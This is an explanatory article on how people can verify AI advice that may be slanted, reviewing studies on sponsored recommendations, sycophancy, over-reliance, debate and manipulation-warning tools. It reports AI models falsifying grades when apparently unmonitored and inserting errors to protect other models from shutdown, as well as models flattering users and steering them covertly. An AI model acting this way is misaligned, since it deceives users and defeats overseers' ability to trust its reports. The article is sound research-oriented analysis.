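# Verifying AI advice that may be slanted: detection, cross-examination and debate

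## What it means to verify advice from an AI

Verifying AI advice means checking whether an AI system's analysis or recommendation is correct before acting on it. People ask AI systems to compare contracts or estimate costs mostly because they lack the time or skill to do the work themselves, so they usually cannot check the answer by redoing it. If the errors were random, people could plan around them by knowing the error rate. Errors that all lean in one direction are harder to plan around, and an AI system's answers can be slanted because of who owns it or how its developer trained it. Psychologists who study how people use machine advice work on this problem, as do AI safety researchers, who expect that people will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

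The *adviser* is the AI system whose analysis or recommendation someone uses. The *decision-maker* is the person who must act on the advice and answer for the result. The *judge* decides which claims to accept under set rules, and may be the decision-maker, another person, or a weaker AI model standing in for a person. *Slanted advice* favours a conclusion for reasons other than the evidence.

Take a city official who must choose between two bids to build a flood barrier, bid A and bid B. She gives both bids to an AI adviser, which recommends A. Behind the recommendation lie a cost estimate with 1,024 items and ten engineering studies of the two designs. The official has a few days and no engineering degree. She also does not know that the adviser secretly favours bid A, in the sense that it would recommend A whatever the estimate and the studies showed. (To say that it "favours" A describes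 a regular lean in its output and assumes nothing about what, if anything, the system wants.)

Slanted advice can still be correct. Bid A may well be the better bid, in which case the official loses nothing by following the advice. But she would have received the same recommendation if bid B were better, so it gives her no information about the bids.

### Four forms of slant

The crudest way to favour bid A is to make a false statement, such as that B's gates failed a pressure test they passed. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a real case. Researchers asked an open-source model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek about Uyghur detention camps in China, and it answered that there was no evidence they existed. Asked the same question, a second model derived from the first pointed to evidence that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs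 in internment facilities.

An adviser can omit evidence without saying anything false, by citing the engineering studies that favour A and leaving out the others. With emphasis, the adviser cites every study but spends the first two pages on the ones that favour A and puts the rest in one paragraph near the end. Framing works through wording and comparison. For example, the adviser might describe a 5% risk of late delivery as "95% likely to finish on time" for A and "a real risk of delay" for B. A fact-checker going through the advice sentence by sentence will catch the false pressure test but may miss the omission, emphasis and framing.

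In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) suggested giving those airlines priority but did not require it. The customer wanted a flight on a fixed route and date and could not see all the options. When the choice was between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the leading models at the time, all of which now have successors, rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

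The models rarely lied about the facts of a flight. Some instead used flattering language for the sponsored option, including Grok 4.1 in 96% of cases and Qwen 3 Next in 66%. Qwen 3 Next also left out prices in roughly a quarter of the comparisons where they would have hurt the sponsor, and Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. The test closest to measuring emphasis had the customer ask to buy from a named airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative unprompted, and Grok 4.1 always did. These results suggest that a decision-maker who checks only for false statements will miss the more common forms of slant.

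### Where slant comes from

The slant in that experiment came from an owner's interest that the researchers had written into the prompt. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a replication on twelve models, one short instruction from the user was enough to remove the slant, except where the sponsored product was harmful.

AI products that people already use can also favor an interested party. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST's summary omits the base rate, which readers need to interpret that ratio. TechRepublic's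 *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives figures for one of the test sets, in which DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, so most answers were free of them. The evaluator has an interest too. NIST's summary quotes the US Commerce Secretary on American dominance in AI, and giving a large multiple without its base rate is an example of framing. It is also unclear from these counts how the slant arose, since a model may absorb a state's narratives from its training text as well as from deliberate instruction.

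Training that rewards approval slants advice in a different direction, towards whatever the user seems to want. Late in training, a chatbot such as ChatGPT goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

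Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that five hundred million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. If the flood-barrier official mentions that she rather likes bid A, a sycophantic adviser will find reasons for A, and she will probably rate the answer highly.

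Slant can also come from a goal that nobody gave the system. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another AI model from shutdown, in some cases by deliberately putting errors into their responses. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, stressed in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting other models. These tests were staged and do not give a rate for ordinary use. They are relevant to advice because some of the models were assigned to grade other models, and a grade is a recommendation that somebody acts on.

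An AI that shows no slant on a few trial questions may still give slanted advice, because the slant can depend on who is asking, the language they use, and whether the AI appears to be monitored. In the airline experiment, the models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49%. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. In the peer-preservation tests, as Fortune describes them, a grading model would sometimes appear to score accurately when the situation suggested that people were monitoring it, and falsify the scores when it suggested that they were not.

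### Verifying and deferring

*Deference* is accepting the adviser's answer without checking it. It is easy to confuse with verification because it can produce very good results. Suppose the adviser is right in 90 out of 100 choices between two options. An official who defers every time is also right 90 times, but catches none of the ten errors.

Now suppose she checks. Let *d* be the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects and *f* the share of right ones that she rejects by mistake. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation means choosing the right one, so her score is

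0.9 × (1 − *f*) + 0.1 × *d*

This beats 0.9 only if *d* is more than nine times *f*. An official who catches half of the errors but throws out one good recommendation in ten ends up at 86%, below the colleague who never checked anything. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that people may err either way, by ignoring an AI assistant out of overconfidence or by following it slavishly. An overall score cannot distinguish someone who checks well from someone who defers and happens to get good advice, so an experiment on over-reliance has to score the cases with wrong advice separately.

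Slant makes an adviser's errors cluster, so the official can't safely defer to an adviser just because it is right 90% of the time. Deferring would be reasonable if the ten errors fell at random among the hundred choices. But an adviser could be right in all ninety choices where its owner has no stake and wrong in all ten where the owner has one, and its record on the ninety would be no guide to the ten. If the flood barrier is one of the ten, an official who defers will get the wrong answer.

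### What stands in the way of checking

The official faces an *information gap* if the adviser has seen evidence that she has not. In this case, it has read all ten studies and she knows only the ones it cited. She faces a *capability gap* if it can reason or calculate beyond what she can follow. Giving her the missing studies closes the information gap, but the capability gap remains if she cannot read a hydraulic model. UK AISI gives the example of an AI system that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

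Lack of time causes much the same problem. The official may be able to check a single item of the cost estimate against a supplier's price, but at ten minutes an item, all 1,024 would take her about 170 hours, more than four working weeks. *Scalable oversight* is the name for methods by which a weaker supervisor can reliably evaluate a stronger AI system. UK AISI describes the idea behind them as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgment is dependable. In the official's case, that would mean finding the few items on which the whole estimate depends.

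Catching errors assumes a *ground truth*, a correct answer established independently of the adviser. UK AISI assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately. For the barrier, some of the ground truth arrives late. The city will know the final cost when the builders finish, and it may wait decades for a flood that tests the design. Experimenters avoid this delay by using questions whose answers they already know. This lets them score a judge exactly, but it is unclear how far the scores apply to decisions like the official's. Part of her choice may have no ground truth, because how much the city should pay for a slightly lower risk of flooding is a question of values. On that question, she can check the adviser's figures but not its conclusion.

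### Why a convincing case is weak evidence

Since she cannot redo the analysis, the official might ask the adviser for its reasons and see whether they persuade her. This can work with human experts, because people can judge an expert's trustworthiness partly from surface features such as tone and confidence, according to UK AISI. It treats whether AI systems give similar signals as an open question. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They found that AI systems moved people's views on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the shift better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r =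 0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

Those listeners were giving opinions on policy and had no particular duty to check anything, so an official with a budget at stake might do better, but her difficulty would remain. A convincing case for A is evidence only to the extent that the adviser can make one more often when A is the better bid than when it is the worse one. Suppose it can do so 95% of the time when A is better and 90% of the time when B is. If she began at even odds, a convincing case should raise her confidence in A to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. A more eloquent adviser makes the problem worse, because as both figures approach 100%, a convincing case stops being evidence for either bid.

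A *protocol* is a fixed set of rules for who speaks, what they may show and how the judge decides. A useful protocol widens the gap between those two figures by making the worse bid harder to defend. In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. *Cross-examination* means questioning an adviser about its claims to expose contradictions or force statements that the judge can check. In *debate*, two AI advisers argue for opposed answers before a judge. The official could question the adviser that recommends A, or bring in a second one to argue for B.

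A protocol can inform a single decision like this one, or it can supply the reward for training an adviser. In training, a developer collects the judge's verdicts over many cases and adjusts the adviser to produce more of what the judge accepted. A mistaken verdict on the barrier leaves the city with one bad contract. But if judges regularly make the same mistake during training, training will push the adviser towards answers that cause it, which affects everyone who later consults that adviser.

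## Whether people notice bad AI advice on their own

Without a protocol, the flood-barrier official has only her own judgment, a search engine and the adviser's answers to her questions. Two well-studied biases can mislead her. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The two can combine. If the official starts out assuming that the machine is right about bid A, she will probably read the engineering studies looking for reasons why it is.

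People can also trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people underweighted AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, so they would scrutinize its confident mistakes the least.

Adding a person to an AI system can therefore make its decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to the summary by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) in *Confirmation Bias*, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses came in decision-making tasks. This is a demanding comparison, because a person can improve a great deal with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone. The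 average loss also disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The combination usually did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This result matters most for verification, because it suggests that people can correct an AI on tasks they do better than it does, whereas the official consulted the adviser because she could not do the work herself.

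Those averages cover errors of every kind, whereas a slanted adviser's errors tend in one direction. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes experiments in which people sorted patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI that was systematically wrong about one mixture, 40/60. Although the task was easy, people with the AI's help made more errors on that mixture than people without it, and almost none on any other.

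### Learning from an adviser's record

A person who cannot judge the advice can try to judge the adviser by its past results. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do this in four experiments. The researchers wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, that people tend to get wrong. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, when does it reach half of its day-10 size? The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. Participants in the first two experiments averaged 49% correct, no better than guessing.

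Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to defend. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows the share of participants who switched.

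| Participant's view of the fifth question | Learned the right answer after each round? | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |
| Confident and correct, one-line hint only (Experiment 3) | Yes | 25% | 6% |
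| Confident and correct, one-line hint only (Experiment 3) | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people learned to discount an adviser that kept being wrong, although 61% of those who were unsure still followed it after seeing it fail four times in a row. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no measurable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Experiments 1 and 2 ran at different times with different students, so Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and the results showed the same pattern.

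In Experiment 3 the adviser's fifth answer was always wrong, so the 67% is the share of people who gave up a correct answer because an adviser with a perfect record argued against it. They had typically been about 95% confident in that answer. They had learned from feedback how far to trust the adviser in general, which doesn't help in spotting the one case where it is wrong. A slanted adviser that is right whenever its owner has no stake in the answer would build up the same kind of record.

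The conversations also made people more confident without making them more accurate. On the final question of Experiment 1, average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

In the hint condition of Experiment 3, participants saw only a line stating which answer was correct, without reasons. Conversation persuaded 42% of people overall and hints 17%, but a good record made both more persuasive. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people treat the adviser's record much as they would that of any other cue, and that the arguments add persuasive force on top. The evidence for this is mixed. Among people who received feedback, the record's effect on the share who switched, the main measure, did not differ significantly between hints and conversations. On a secondary measure, the shift in people's confidence, the gap between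 a good record and a bad one was 37 percentage points in conversation and 18 with hints, and the difference between these gaps only just reached statistical significance.

Earlier research gave more reason for hope. Jones and colleagues cite work from 2000 by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Those participants were guessing the dates of historical events, and anyone who knows roughly when the US Constitution was written can see that 1450 is a terrible guess. An adviser that picks one of two answers reveals much less about its competence, and a chatbot can explain away an answer that looks implausible.

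The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were adults recruited online like the other participants. Everyone received feedback. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%, including conversations in which the two agreed from the start. In first conversations that began in disagreement, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and the humans 50%, so the AI had its advantage before participants had seen any adviser's track record. Trust in the AI started so high that it had little room to grow. On the final question, participants followed the AI in 90% of cases if it had been right every time and in 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance.

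One likely reason is that the humans often argued badly even when the researchers had given them the right answer to defend. They made false statements, such as that the helium in a balloon makes it defy gravity, in 35% of those conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The participants did not know in advance whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly.

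### Whether wrong advice sounds wrong

If false answers were harder to defend than true ones, people could learn something from how well an adviser argued, even without knowing the adviser's track record. Jones and colleagues found that true answers were more persuasive only in some conditions. In Experiment 1, the adviser persuaded people of true answers 76% of the time and of false ones 82% of the time. The researchers then combined the first conversations of all four experiments with the last ones of Experiments 1, 2 and 4, where the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. In these conversations, AI advisers won 81% of disagreements when they were right and 71% when they were wrong.

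By the arithmetic used earlier for the two bids, finding the AI persuasive is only weak evidence that its answer is right. Someone who starts at even odds and is persuaded should raise her confidence in the answer to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.71), or about 53%. On the final question of Experiment 4, the human advisers persuaded people of true answers 65% of the time and of false ones 33%, so being persuaded by one of them would justify about 66% confidence. GPT-5's rates on the same question were 78% and 63%, which would justify about 55%.

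The advantage of true answers depended on how confident participants already were. At 50% initial confidence, true answers were about one percentage point more persuasive than false ones, and at 90% they were about 17 points more persuasive. Most of this increase came from participants who were confident and correct, because they became hard to persuade to change their answers. But participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People mostly consult an adviser about things they are unsure of, and when participants were unsure, the quality of the argument gave them almost no help in telling true answers from false ones.

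Some of the advantage also came from AI advisers abandoning their position, which they did in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer and in one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 conceded most before they tested GPT-5, but GPT-4.5 had conceded on the remaining questions too. Newer models may therefore concede less often when a decision-maker questions their slanted advice.

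Participants sometimes noticed errors but didn't act on them. In Experiment 1, they rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them followed it. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, people without feedback resisted false answers more than true ones, but this did not make them warier of the same adviser later. Participants were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, they thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong adviser had made mistakes and that it had been instructed to mislead them. The distinction matters to the official because an adviser that makes honest mistakes needs checking everywhere, while a slanted one needs checking most where somebody stands to gain.

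Training may make false answers even harder to tell from true ones. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training language models on human approval could make their wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them, though the models they used are now well out of date. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which showed that signals based on approval could distort a widely used product. Flattery is a different fault from convincing error, but the two may be connected. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the only tactic in an adviser's opening message that predicted whether the adviser would win. On comparable questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. When defending false answers, however, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed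 both models to persuade, so these figures cannot show whether approval training still has the effect that Wen and colleagues described.

### Checking by conversation and by research

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people tried to check an AI's answers, first by questioning it and then by researching online. The questions, each with two options, came from contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants in the first experiment averaged 55% correct on their own. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was mostly but not always right. At that accuracy, checking the AI's answers beats accepting them all only if people reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones.

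In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, for a median of about seven minutes per question. Their instructions taught them tactics such as asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, according to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper. They answered 71% of the questions correctly, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. Each person faced one question that the AI had answered wrongly when the researchers put it directly, and 72 of the 192 got that question right, a catch rate of 37.5%. To score 71% overall, they must also have rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers, so they would have needed to catch more than half of the wrong ones to beat 75%.

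Even 37.5% overstates how well people detected errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer when the participant asked. In another 12, the participant had, for example, entered the wrong choice by accident, already known the answer, or got it right without learning anything useful. In the remaining 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that deceives competently or holds a consistent but false view.

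Half of the participants had first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. They were not significantly more accurate overall than the rest (73% against 69%), but they did better on the questions where the AI was wrong. They also moved less towards the AI's answer in general, which fits older findings that considering the opposite case reduces confirmation bias. The researchers had not planned the analysis that found the improvement on questions where the AI was wrong, so that result needs repeating, but it suggests that a judge's prior belief about which answer the AI favours could matter in a debate too.

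The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain, paid them $17.50 a question, and gave them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancer estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, for testing its answer. The research questions did not help. The half that received them scored 73% at the end, and the other half scored 74%. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

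Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answer, and two scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers lowered the best researchers' scores, but these results give no sign that the answers helped.

Doing their own research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their notes suggest this was because many took finding no contradiction as proof that the AI was right. One who could not follow a legal question wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

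A fruitless search does justify some extra confidence. Suppose the official starts out 75% sure of a recommendation, and her research would lead her to find the error in a wrong one 30% of the time and never to doubt a right one. If she finds nothing, she should become 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or about 81%, sure. But in three out of ten cases of wrong advice she would find the error, and her confidence would fall to zero. Her average confidence in wrong recommendations should therefore drop from 75% to about 57%. Someone who weighs evidence correctly will, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers by researching them, but the freelancers gained confidence, as did a second group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only twelve questions, which may have been unusually misleading.

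### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

These results seem to conflict with a well-known, more hopeful finding by Bowman and colleagues (2022). In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who chatted with a fallible language model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information had helped. If so, ordinary conversation would already be a workable way to supervise a stronger system.

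Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found a different pattern in one of the two tasks, a set of multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge called MMLU. Participants who got a question right sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who got it wrong sent 5.6. Participants did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. If questioning had exposed errors, one might expect more accurate answers after longer conversations. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

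That strategy can beat both partners without anyone detecting a single error. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, the model is right on a share *m*, and what the person knows is unrelated to where the model fails. The combined score is

*k* + (1 − *k*) × *m*

This exceeds the model's own score by *k* × (1 − *m*). A person who knows 40% of the answers and works with a model that is right 70% of the time will score 82%, a gain of 12 percentage points. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the gain shrinks to 0.8 points, and it disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can. The remaining errors are then all on questions the person cannot answer, where she accepts the model's answer. The official is in much the same position with the hydraulic studies, because she knows nothing about them that the adviser does not.

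The reanalysis cannot prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if questioning helped a little. The reanalysis also does not explain the results on the other task, QuALITY, in which people answered questions about long stories with too little time to read them. The number of messages was unrelated to accuracy on that task, and few people could have known the answers beforehand. Working with the model did help them, but the transcripts do not show that deferring to it was the reason.

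### How far this applies to professionals

Most of these participants were students or online workers answering quiz questions they had no reason to care about. The official has days instead of minutes, colleagues to consult and a reputation to lose. She may also know her field, even if she is not an engineer.

Expertise does not remove the problem. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. The experts were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. They could judge the work themselves, so they faced no information gap and little capability gap. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22%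 further from an objective rating if they believed the score came from an AI rather than a colleague.

When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect for harsh scores to teachers crediting the AI with more ability and responsibility, as if strictness showed competence. Monash Business School reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology deferred most. A harsh adviser could benefit from this deference, for instance when it finds fault with bid B. The experiment compares the two labels, so the 22% does not measure how many errors the teachers missed in total.

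Doctors may behave similarly. DHInsights, a digital health publication, describes a 2026 study in which medical professionals assessed a treatment for an invented disease, using patient groups that an AI had classified wrongly. They leaned towards the AI's classification even when the results contradicted it. But doctors can't use most of their medical knowledge on an invented disease, so the study may reveal little about how specialists treat patients in their own fields. Studies that use laypeople in place of doctors have a different limitation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* points out that physicians usually treat a missed diagnosis and a false alarm as different kinds of mistake with different consequences, while laypeople in a simulated medical task may not.

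Colleagues might help more. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared teams assessing whether research in quantitative social science could be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an aid did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. This suggests that groups with relevant skills benefit from keeping control of the work. The study did not test whether they would notice an adviser that favoured one conclusion.

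Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to mislead, but people who rated their own expertise highly were not. Participants were not paid for accuracy, so they may have cared less about being right than the official would. The bonuses in the freelancer experiment partly address that objection, but $15 is a much weaker incentive than being accountable to a city for a failed flood barrier.

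Other differences make the official's task harder than the participants' was. Participants who learned to distrust a bad adviser did so because the researchers told them the right answer immediately after every question. The official will get feedback late, when an overrun could have many other explanations. Unless somebody audits the adviser on questions with known answers, her position is closer to that of the participants who received no feedback. The laboratory advisers were also unusually blunt. When GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 defended a false answer, 94% of conversations included at least one false statement that a participant could in principle have looked up. An adviser that favours bid A only by leaving out studies would give the official no false statement to find.

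## Warnings, source checks and audits that expose slant

People seldom notice slanted advice by themselves, so the official might want help detecting it. She could look for a label disclosing the adviser's interests, run software that monitors the conversation, compare the advice with its sources, ask a second AI, or have the city audit the adviser's past answers. These aids use different information, which largely determines what they can catch. A label can disclose only the interests that the owner knows about and admits. Software that reads only the conversation cannot detect that half the engineering studies are missing from it.

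### Labels that disclose an interest

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers that included a test of labels. Each participant chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue and could then keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so participants unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

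| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

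The detection score comes from a survey after the task. Participants reported whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Most of the low scores therefore reflect people who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

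The labels and warning roughly doubled the detection score, but 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book. The drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant, and judging by the standard errors, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 12 percentage points to no fall at all. The detection score of 35.1% also seems oddly low for people who had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have counted sponsorship as a form of bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

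A book labelled as sponsored may still have suited the reader, and the worst outcome was a dull book. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell by only about five percentage points, whether or not the books had been labelled. The official has much more to lose and might take a label more seriously, but the result gives a city little reason to think that a line reading "this adviser's owner has a stake in bid A" would protect it.

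The concealment condition is closer to her situation, because nobody has told her that the adviser favours A. Hiding the persuasion halved its effect, from about 41 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance to 21. But participants still chose sponsored books twice as often as chance would predict, and fewer than one in six reported any bias. An owner willing to give up some influence can therefore make slant much harder to notice. Labels also don't help with slant that the owner doesn't know about, such as a lean that the model absorbed from its training text.

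### Warnings during the conversation

A warning tool looks for signs of manipulation as the adviser writes, so it doesn't rely on the owner to disclose an interest. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to such warnings. The 488 participants asked an AI adviser about a personal matter, such as managing money. The researchers had told the adviser, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to steer participants towards something harmful, such as risky investments, without revealing that it had an aim.

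About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the adviser's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under any reply that used a manipulative tactic labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might affect the reader and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, counted the tactics used so far.

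Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Without DISARM, their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the view the adviser was pushing. With DISARM, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Participants with DISARM also trusted the adviser's intentions less and rated its advice as more biased. DISARM had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow the advice than on how ethical or reliable they thought the adviser was. In the experiments on track records, too, people often followed an adviser they had rated as unreliable.

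Few participants used the warnings to start checking facts. Smith and colleagues classified the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent and found no pushback in about 40% of them and requests for sources or proof in only 1%. The warnings seem to have helped people hold on to their own view, which is useful when they have one, but the official has no independent view of the hydraulic studies.

These results depend on accurate tags, which DISARM got from a source that is not available outside the laboratory. The adviser was instructed to plan before each reply which tactic and hidden aim to use, if any, and DISARM displayed that plan. The researchers also had a language model try to identify the tactics from the text alone, but its agreement with two human annotators was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators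 agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.35 to 0.49. If careful human readers disagree about which tactic a reply uses, software may struggle to identify it reliably for an official.

The experiment could not test the effect of a tag under honest advice because every participant talked to a manipulative adviser. Participants may have learned to discount manipulative passages in particular, or they may have become suspicious of everything the adviser wrote. Either would reduce the shift in belief, but general suspicion would also lead people to reject good advice.

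*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that had to detect manipulation from the text. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. In ten of its 28 turns, the chatbot followed instructions to manipulate the user, for example by flattering them, favouring a brand or claiming to have human memories. A separate AI model read each exchange. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and showed the suspected type, with a question prompting the user to think again.

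Participants who could dismiss these warnings followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while participants without the tool followed 71.7%. In one case, the chatbot warmly described a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the participants without the tool chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings.

A version that required users to write a reply before continuing the conversation did no better. Participants who used it followed 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rate with no tool. Briefings before the conversation lowered the rate to about 60%, also not a significant difference. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment cannot show which form of warning works best, but it gives a reason to doubt that making people think harder about each warning will help.

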